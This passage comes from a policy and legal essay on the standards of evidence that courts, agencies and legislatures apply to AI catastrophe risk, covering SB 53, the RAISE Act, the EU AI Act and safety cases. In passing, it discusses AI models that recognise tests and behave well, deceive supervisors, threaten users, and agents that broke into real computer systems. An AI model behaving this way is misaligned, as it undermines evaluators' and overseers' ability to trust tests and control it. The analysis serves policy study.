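Wendy Wagner, another Texas law professor, thinks the proposal misunderstands what agencies do. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (Wagner, 2003) describes risk assessment as a "zigzag" between science and policy. An agency that sets a limit for a pollutant in drinking water must first decide how much risk to tolerate, such as one cancer per million people. Scientists can then find the dose that gives tumors to half the laboratory mice. But someone has to decide whether to count benign tumors, how to estimate the effect of much smaller doses, and how to use results in mice to predict effects in people. Research can narrow these choices, but it often leaves several plausible answers.

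A judge could see each of these policy choices as the kind of "analytical gap" found in *Joiner*. An expert witness who can't close such a gap may have to stay silent, but an agency with a duty to protect the public has to choose some assumption. Raul and Dwyer partly accommodate this by asking agencies to disclose their assumptions, and they insist that judges would not make policy. But a company can attack a cautious assumption as unreliable science, and a judge may not notice that the dispute is about how cautious to be.

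Raul and Dwyer rely on a 1995 article in which Wagner accused agencies of a "science charade", presenting policy choices as scientific findings to avoid criticism. Wagner agrees with them that agencies should be more open, but not that the underlying studies are bad. She found only one clear example of bad science in an EPA rulemaking, the agency's use of a gas model for a solid. She thinks the weaker research comes from companies seeking permits and licenses.

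Wagner's evidence for EPA's competence is decent but not overwhelming. In a survey of people inside and outside the agency, 8 percent rated its science poor, 44 percent fair, 33 percent good and 14 percent very good. Wagner considers this adequate to good, although slightly more than half rated the science fair or poor. Her better point is that agencies already face several checks, including scientific advisory boards, outside peer review, Congress and ordinary lawsuits. Supporters of another check should show that it would catch errors these miss.

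David Bernstein is a more surprising critic, because he defends strict screening of experts in court. In an abstract published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he doubts that judges understand science better than agencies do. He also thinks many complaints about agencies' science are really complaints about how cautious the law requires agencies to be, which *Daubert* cannot fix. He notes that Rule 702 requires courts to exclude speculation about past events, while agencies often have to speculate about future risks. Courts also make forecasts, as the merger cases show, but his point holds for agencies required by statute to prevent harm before anyone can prove it.

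### A complaint form instead of a judge

Congress had already moved part of the way toward regulatory *Daubert*. The Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending law for fiscal year 2001, lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published and appeal within the agency if it refuses. *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act* (Wagner 2004) compares these requests to motions to exclude an expert's testimony. Requesters often want the agency to withdraw a study entirely, and they often present objections to the agency's policy choices as objections to the reliability of its science.

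EPA received about one request a month in the early years. A law firm asked it to correct a 1986 guide that warned mechanics about asbestos in car brakes. Farm and industry groups challenged EPA's use of research suggesting that the weedkiller atrazine disrupts hormones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes much environmental regulation, asked several agencies to stop distributing a national climate assessment because it considered the assessment's models unreliable. The agencies refused, and the institute sued but later dropped the case.

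The act subjects published warnings to more scrutiny than companies' own claims. Wagner notes that the government's guidelines exempt some information that regulated companies submit. An agency could therefore have to defend its warning about a product while the manufacturer's reassuring data was examined less closely.

Raul and Dwyer expected courts to become involved in at least some of these disputes. But in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, and dismissed a salt industry group's challenge to government statements about salt and blood pressure. Because judges don't enforce the act, it works more like a complaints procedure than like *Daubert*.

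### The expert who kept her data secret

Agencies also decide individual claims, in hearings that are closer to trials. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for Social Security disability benefits because of physical and mental illness. A vocational expert testified that he could still do certain sedentary jobs and that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. She said her figures came partly from her own surveys. When Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys, she refused because they were in confidential client files, and the official hearing the case did not make her produce them.

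The rules of evidence do not apply at Social Security disability hearings, but the agency's findings need substantial evidence. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that an expert's testimony can meet this standard even if she keeps her data private. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the threshold "is not high", but that a refusal to share data could still count against an expert, depending on the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the government should not be able to defeat a claim with conclusions from evidence it would not show the claimant.

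Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar, criticized the decision, arguing that even an agency that is not bound by the rules of evidence must have support for its findings. Judge Posner had taken a similar view. A Federalist Society paper on climate regulation quotes him as saying that *Daubert* does not bind agencies but its "spirit" applies to their proceedings.

This criticism is more persuasive for Biestek's hearing than for most safety rules. Researchers can count sorting jobs, the expert said she had the data, and she could perhaps have removed her clients' names. Nobody was asking the agency to wait for science that did not exist. Even when an agency has a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, that reason may not excuse hiding the evidence it has.

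### The 2025 order on "gold standard" science

President Trump revived the dispute on May 23, 2025, by signing an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It requires federal agencies to conduct and manage research that is reproducible, transparent, collaborative, built around hypotheses that evidence could disprove, subject to unbiased peer review, and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must also be open about error and uncertainty, skeptical of their own findings, and willing to accept negative results.

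Other provisions require agencies to disclose the data and models behind influential findings, with exceptions to protect national security and confidential business information. Agencies must also explain uncertainties and consider the "weight of scientific evidence", which means judging each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance and then combining the pieces. On paper, this requirement answers McGarity's main objection. But the measures of quality include replicability and data transparency, so an official could use them to discount a study whose researchers had promised patients confidentiality.

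Both *Daubert* and the order address testing, peer review and error. They differ most in who applies the standard. A trial judge is independent of both sides, while the order has a senior appointee in each agency oversee complaints of violations. That process can lead to corrections of scientific information, and thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use this power to overrule researchers. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order, but they can still challenge an agency's final rule under other laws.

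The White House science office issued guidance on the new standard in June 2025, and agencies including the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and NASA published plans for carrying it out that August. A dispute over climate science gives some idea of how much the standard restrains officials. In July 2025 the Energy Department released a report by five scientists it had selected, who played down the dangers of climate change. EPA cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of the report. When EPA completed the withdrawal in February 2026, it relied mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act.

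The other dispute, over acetaminophen and autism, came four months after Trump signed the order. The FDA acknowledged uncertainty in its press release, as the order requires, but its commissioner made a claim on television without doing so. Two disputes are too few to support a general conclusion, but they suggest that a standard enforced by an administration's own appointees may do little to restrain its leaders.

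The order covers the scientific information that federal agencies use in their decisions, though it does not single out AI. It should therefore apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, when the center's results inform policy. It does not bind Congress, the states or AI companies.

Under the order's most important provision for AI catastrophe, officials should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. An official who wanted to ignore catastrophic risk could cite this provision, but a colleague could answer that the worst case is pertinent to any decision about preventing catastrophes. The order gives no figure for "highly unlikely". Many people would call a 1 percent chance of disaster highly unlikely, yet that chance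 can be enough to justify a precaution under Kaplan's formula.

### Evidence held by AI companies

The best part of regulatory *Daubert* for AI is the duty to disclose assumptions. An agency that restricts a model for deceiving its supervisors in a staged test should explain how it classified ambiguous answers, why it thinks the test predicts real-world behavior, and what result would change its mind. It can do this even if the feared catastrophe has never happened. It should have the same duty when it decides that a danger is too remote to regulate, since *State Farm* itself concerned a government decision to drop a safety requirement.

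The demand for proven methods is much less suitable. A strict judge could reject any rule based on forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because such forecasts have no known error rate. Raul and Dwyer accept that review should be more lenient when a question is hard to define. They also cite with approval a 2001 appeals court decision about phosphorus in water. The court declined to demand a rigorous method because doing so could stop EPA from acting against a clear danger it could not quantify. But everyone agreed that too much phosphorus pollutes water, while experts disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control at all. An AI agency would therefore have to do more than point out that the risk is hard to measure.

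McGarity's argument also applies to AI, subject to the caution about independence. Incidents, experiments on models, and arguments about how systems learn may each be weak evidence alone but stronger together. However, many of the experiments test similar models, and researchers may share assumptions about what the results mean. An agency that counted ten such papers as ten independent warnings would overstate its case.

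Bernstein's doubts about judges are also relevant, but his comparison assumes that an agency has its own expertise. EPA could call on hundreds of scientists, while a new AI agency might have only a small staff and depend on the companies it regulates to explain their systems. In that case, it would need outside reviewers who do not work for those companies, and judges would have more reason to ask whether it had consulted such reviewers.

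Wagner's concern about missing research may matter most. Wagner observes that regulation can discourage companies from studying their products' harms, because the results are as likely to bring more restrictions as fewer. AI developers have the best access to their own models and control much of the testing. If an agency could act only on evidence that met a courtroom standard, a developer could protect itself by not running revealing tests or by keeping the results private. It could then attack outside researchers for working without full access.

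An older dispute offers a partial solution. When EPA tightened its limits on fine particles in the air, it relied on a Harvard study of their health risks in six cities. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. EPA then hired the Health Effects Institute, an independent research organization, which reanalyzed the data without publishing them and largely confirmed the results. Independent testers could examine an AI company's confidential records in the same way. This would give the agency better evidence than the vocational expert provided in Biestek's hearing, without forcing the company to publish its trade secrets.

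An agency also needs a policy for when a company refuses to cooperate. Wagner attributes much of the anger over agency science to the lack of clear rules on how much evidence a company needs to overturn a protective assumption. A legislature could let an AI regulator presume that certain systems are dangerous until their developers produce specified test results. It would have to write that power into the statute, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar presumption in the Benzene case after finding that Congress had not authorized it. A safe system would also have to be able to pass the tests, or the presumption would amount to a ban.

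## What standard of evidence do AI policymakers use now?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required AI developers to guard against unprecedented disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. The veto intensified a dispute about how much evidence AI policy needs. Legislators in California and New York have since largely avoided that dispute by requiring companies to disclose what they know about the dangers of their own systems.

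### A veto in the name of science

SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models.

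In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Newsom's message contains two different standards of evidence. One is analysis of AI's trajectory, which presumably means measuring how fast AI's abilities are growing and projecting them forward, much as the EPA relied on trends and projections to restrict leaded gasoline. The other appears where he praises federal work on "demonstrable risks" and his own bills on "specific, known risks". A state that can act only on known dangers can do very little about a catastrophe that would be the first of its kind.

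Newsom's most specific objection concerned which models the bill covered. Coverage depended on a model's cost and the computing power used to train it, and he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This objection had little to do with either standard, and more research on whether AI could cause a catastrophe would not have answered it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that some of the world's leading AI experts had shaped it, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence. The experts' involvement shows that informed people took the danger seriously but, like Altman's signature on the 2023 extinction statement, doesn't provide a way to measure it.

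Newsom then asked three academics for help, according to Courthouse News: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. In June 2025, the working group he convened recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A state can require all three without first showing that a catastrophe is likely. Newsom signed SB 53, a bill based on these recommendations, exactly one year after the veto.

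### What "evidence-based" means to each side

Li also co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) with sixteen others, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

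Kaplan's formula partly supports them, since it sets a higher threshold for costlier measures. But even the $1 trillion ban in the earlier example was worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe was above 20 percent, and few people would call 20 percent a high standard of proof.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also prefer questions they can measure, and many work for AI companies or have taken money from them. Some dangers leave no trace until they cause a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for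 example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that killed its crew.

These are good reasons not to be reassured by a lack of evidence, but they don't show how large any particular danger is. Selection can also exaggerate a risk, because an experiment in which a model lies to its supervisors gets far more attention than one in which it behaves well.

One paper compares calls for evidence-based AI policy to the campaigns against regulating tobacco and fossil fuels. It prints three similar-sounding quotations without names, leaving the reader to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", one is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one is from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

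The resemblance shows that an industry can use a demand for proof to delay regulation, but not that the demand is unreasonable for AI. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had called it a cause, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. There is much less evidence for an AI catastrophe. The examples chosen for the comparison are also dangers that turned out to be real. Someone who had asked for better evidence that silicone implants caused connective tissue disease would have been making the same demand, and would have been right to make it.

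Casper and colleagues also complain that five members of Bommasani's group did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing information.

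"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, pay independent experts to do the same, and monitor what happens after release. They would also document their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. Other goals include publishing these records, labeling AI-generated content, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By the paper's assessment, as of February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen goals, and the United States and Britain each met one.

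Supporters of registration call its downside practically negligible, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration, but a duty to publish opinions about catastrophe is more open to challenge in court, and independent assessments cost more. Reports are also worthless if an agency has nobody qualified to read them or would never act on them.

The two groups agree about most of this. Members of Bommasani's group have since recommended testing before release and monitoring after it, disclosure of safety practices, and legal protection for outside researchers. They have also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty. They are warier than Casper's group of using computing power to decide which developers a rule should cover, although Casper's group defends that use mainly for process rules.

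The remaining dispute is over when a government should adopt an expensive restriction, and neither group gives a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues favor "if-then" rules, in which policymakers decide in advance how they will respond if certain evidence appears. For example, a legislature could require stronger security for any model that passes a specified test of skill at building weapons. People who disagree about whether a model will ever pass that test could still vote for the law. If-then rules work badly when the first clear sign of a danger would be the disaster itself.

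### The evidence dilemma

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a regular review of the science. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has over 100 expert contributors and describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious dangers.

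Policymakers have to choose between risking false positives and risking false negatives, and AI changes while people study it. Acetaminophen is the same molecule today as when the first worrying studies appeared, so each new study improved on the last. But by the time researchers finish a long study of an AI system, its developer has usually replaced it. The review covers only evidence published before December 2025.

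Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. It is robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future abilities, it consists of modeling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They conclude that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but are improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision.

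They also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be afterwards. Test scores often overstate how well a system handles real work. Tests could also miss a dangerous ability, because models have become better at telling a test from ordinary use.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a test would expose a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower her estimate to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model would recognize the test half the time and behave well, the test would catch only 40 percent of dangerous models, and a clean result would lower her estimate only to about 6 percent.

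The review makes no policy recommendations, so it offers no solution to the dilemma. The word "dilemma" also makes the choice look starker than it is. A legislature can require disclosure now and decide later whether to impose restrictions, which is roughly what California and New York have done.

### The wording of the laws

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

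The law's standard of evidence is that a risk must be "foreseeable" and "material". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could anticipate it, and a risk is material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. Neither word requires the harm to be likely, and the law sets no minimum probability. The threshold of 50 deaths also makes the evidence easier to assemble, because developers can learn from past chemical attacks and industrial accidents. It also lets legislators support the law without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

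New York first chose stricter wording. Its original RAISE Act treated a developer as responsible only if harm was a "probable consequence" of its activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The original act also barred developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required annual independent audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendments she signed in March removed the ban and the audit requirement and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk.

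California also dropped an audit requirement. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to get annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires them to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an auditor to confirm what they write.

In the European Union's AI Act of 2024, "systemic risk" covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

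| Law | Words that set the bar | What they lead to | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A ban on release, safety plans and audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, original text | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | A ban on release, safety plans and audits | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Published safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
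| RAISE Act, amended text | The same, and "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |

The European Commission's power to enforce these duties was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank briefing on the scientific review of the same name. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict or recall a model where necessary. These powers allow it to act before harm occurs. The requirement that concern be substantiated is close to the European court's rule in *Pfizer* against acting on purely hypothetical risks.

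### What would the state have to prove?

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties fall on developers whose group has annual revenue above $500 million. To enforce those duties, the state would have to prove that a company failed to publish its safety plan, ignored the plan, concealed an incident or misled the public. These are adjudicative facts about what one company did, and trial procedure suits them well. The state would not have to prove in court that a model could cause a catastrophe, because the legislature dealt with the general question of danger when it passed the law.

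This design lets companies set much of the evidential standard. Each large developer chooses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, though it must publish them. The state can hold a developer to a promise to stop a release whenever a test shows a certain ability, but it can enforce little if the developer promises only to consider the results carefully. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

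The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Cooley puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York law.

### Making the developer show safety

A stricter law could require a developer to show that its system is safe before releasing it. Companies in several dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after the *Piper Alpha* platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

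A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. It would split this into smaller claims: that its tests covered the hardest steps in making such a weapon, that the testers drew out everything the model could do, and that later changes to the model will not add the missing skills. Each claim would need its own evidence. An examiner who doubted the second claim could ask whether the model had recognized that it was being tested.

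*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the model is able to, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even without them, or that other AI systems which have proved trustworthy judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it will fail as models become more capable. The others depend much more on assumptions about how a model will behave when nobody is checking.

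The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the evidence is mixed. In the example of the model that recognizes tests, a clean result left a 6 percent chance that the model was dangerous. On that evidence, a regulator who had to show that the model was probably dangerous would lose, and so would a developer who had to show that the chance was below 1 percent.

Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to run revealing tests, since they need the results to get permission. Some companies already act on a version of this principle. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But these companies acted voluntarily, and a competitor could decide differently.

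The value of a safety case depends on how well it is examined. Fourteen people died in 2006 when a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, although the military had a safety case for it. The official inquiry found that the engineers who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistakes.

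Shifting the burden of proof also doesn't settle how safe is safe enough. Russell suggested that people would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. A developer would need about 300 million attempts without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that failures happen less than once in 100 million attempts. The tests would also have to resemble real use. A regulator who demanded that much evidence would in effect ban the technology.

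### What to borrow from the courtroom

Besides deciding whether to admit evidence, courts have useful ways of examining it. One is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. But Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could later show the documents to a jury. Because a company cannot hand over a record it never made, policymakers have to require companies to create records as well as disclose them. SB 53 does some of this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI.

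SB 53 gives outsiders less access to evidence than a litigant would get. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. A court would often let the other side's expert read such material under a confidentiality order, and a legislature could give independent researchers the same access.

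Judges can also appoint their own experts, as they did in the breast implant litigation. An AI agency could similarly choose the people who examine a safety case and charge the developer for their time. Assessors whom the developer picks and pays have a reason to please it.

Policymakers could adopt cross-questioning just as easily. OSHA already lets participants in its rulemaking hearings question one another's witnesses. A legislative committee could question Russell about the extinction estimates he cited, give them little weight, and still consider his account of how a catastrophe might happen.

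A fourth courtroom practice is punishment for lying. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception matters because honest forecasts are often wrong. California also protects employees who report these risks, and they may be the only witnesses to what a company knows. New York removed its equivalent protection when it amended the RAISE Act.

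Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would help a judge decide whether the company had been careless. The comparison would help less if the whole industry was careless. None of the governments they surveyed had adopted this idea.

### When AI agents enter real systems

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got into the computer systems of real organizations, in some cases while developers were testing the agents. Because these incidents involved other people's computers, they are in one respect better evidence than a staged experiment, in which a skeptic can say the model was only playing a part.

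For an AI system to cause mass deaths after escaping human control, it would have to break in somewhere, avoid detection or survive an attempt to remove it, gain the means to do great harm, and then do it. The incidents confirm that the first step is possible, but they provide much less evidence about the others.

How much they should change an official's mind depends on what she believed before. Suppose she thought there was a 50 percent chance that agents could break into real systems, and a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe if they could. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe was therefore 0.75 percent. Once she learns that they can, her estimate rises to 1.5 percent, which is above the 1 percent at which the $10 billion measure in the earlier example became worth its cost. A colleague who had always assumed that agents could break in has no reason to change his estimate.

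People discovered these intrusions, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests they can still catch such systems. But nobody can know how many others went unnoticed.

California's law would not require developers to report many events of this kind. Cyberattacks without human oversight are among the acts in its definition of catastrophic risk, but a developer must report an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A company whose agent broke into a hospital's computers and was caught before it hurt anyone might not have to report it. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from, and an AI regulator has even more reason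 to do so because there has been no AI catastrophe to study.

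## If a court excludes AI catastrophe testimony, may policymakers disregard it?

A legislator who opposes new rules on advanced AI could point out that Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept Stuart Russell's opinion about catastrophe from the jury. If the warning was not good enough for nine jurors, she might ask, why should it be good enough for a statute? Her argument would go like this:

1. A court excluded expert testimony about AI catastrophe.
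2. It did so because the expert's method was unreliable.
3. What is unreliable in court is unreliable for every purpose.
4. Policymakers should give unreliable testimony no weight.
5. So they should give this testimony no weight.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, but each of them claims too much.

### What the judge let in

The judge excluded only one of Russell's four opinions. A legislator who wants to follow the court would have to take the other three seriously, including his warning about misuse and malfunction. Those two risks cover much of what California's SB 53 addresses, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is being misused and one that evades human control is malfunctioning.

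Another judge might also have admitted the testimony. Federal courts disagreed, on similar evidence, about whether experts could testify that the drug Parlodel caused strokes and heart attacks. If a ruling on admissibility settled what policymakers may believe, the answer would depend on which court heard the case.

### Why judges exclude evidence

The second premise is that the judge excluded Russell's opinion because his method was unreliable. Judges exclude evidence for several reasons, and only some of those reasons give people outside the courtroom cause to doubt the evidence. Three of the examples below come from the order on Russell, which also covers many other evidence disputes.

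| Reason for exclusion | Example | Is it a reason to doubt the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable method | A pharmacy professor in the Tylenol suits said that 28 days' use doubled the risk of autism, which his studies did not show | Yes, because the claim loses its support, though it could still be true |
| Poor fit | Musk offered a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left, to help show that Musk had not sued too late | No |
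| Unfair prejudice | OpenAI's co-defendant Microsoft wanted to keep out its own expert's family lawsuit | No |
| Procedure | Two state attorneys general did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, but nobody from their offices would testify | Only slightly, because no one can cross-examine the source |

A state senator studying OpenAI could reasonably want to read the executive's posts and ask the attorneys general why they did not object. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also treated two articles differently for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. It did not let Musk's lawyers use a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal as chief executive because its author was not a witness, but it let them use an *Economist* article by two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, because both had answered questions under oath.

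The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion partly because he was passing on other people's probabilities, which is a procedural objection, and partly because she thought the figures could prejudice the jury. But she also called them "unsupported assertions", which is a criticism of the figures themselves. Her ruling therefore gives policymakers a reason to doubt the borrowed probabilities, but not Russell's account of how a catastrophe could happen, which she did not assess.

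Prejudice also works differently in a legislature. Fear of extinction has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its promises, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate a danger has to think about that danger. Fear can still make her overreact, but she cannot avoid that by refusing to hear about it.

### Five cancers in every thousand people

The third premise, that evidence too unreliable for a court is too unreliable for everyone, is sometimes wrong because the evidence bears on a different question from the one the court must answer. A court decides whether something caused a particular injury, while a regulator decides whether a risk is large enough to study or limit.

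The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson invented an example that separates the two. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five people in every thousand who are exposed to it:

| Chemical | Cancer | Rate without exposure | Rate with exposure | Chance that the chemical caused a given exposed patient's cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
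| A | A rare liver cancer | Almost 0 | 0.5 percent | Nearly certain |
| B | Leukemia | 1.0 percent | 1.5 percent | About one in three |
| C | Lung cancer | 10.0 percent | 10.5 percent | About one in twenty |

People who got liver cancer from chemical A could win in court. The leukemia patients would probably lose for the same reason as Ana Brandt. The lung cancer patients might not even be able to show that chemical C is dangerous, since such a small increase is hard to tell from chance. (Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to each chemical. That is also too few to show B's effect clearly, but 5,000 would be enough.) A regulator who knows these rates has equal reason to act against all three chemicals. Each risk is five times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable official might act on.

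She may have trouble knowing the rate for chemical C. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of people reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10 percent or more. If the disease normally kills one person in ten, a chemical could kill another one in a hundred without anyone noticing. The usual proposed limits for a tolerable risk of death are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. To protect people from risks that exceed those limits but are too small for such studies to detect, a regulator has to rely on animal studies and on theories about how a chemical affects the body, which are the kinds of evidence that plaintiffs' experts often fail to get before a jury.

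So the third premise is false as it stands. Hansson's example shows that good evidence can be insufficient for a lawsuit and still sufficient for a regulation. But he stipulated the rates in that example, which nobody can do for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nor does the example show that bad evidence is any better when policymakers use it.

### A number without a derivation

The legislator can use that distinction to repair her argument. She can accept that a regulator may act on a one-in-three chance, or a much smaller one, but object to figures that nobody can derive. Russell could not say in his deposition where the widely quoted estimates of extinction risk came from, and he would know no more at a legislative hearing. The estimates might even do more harm there, because legislators each have only a few minutes for questions, while OpenAI's lawyers could question him for hours. Rule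 702 is also fairly easy to meet, so evidence that fails it for lack of any method is probably weak outside court too.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, make the fullest case for this view. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would believe them and people would ask for their evidence. They argue that a government that restricts people because of a forecast owes them an explanation, and that it should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would leave everyone who benefits from such models worse off.

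They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared human extinction caused by AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these events is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

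Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid although none has hit the Earth in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them extrapolate to larger ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

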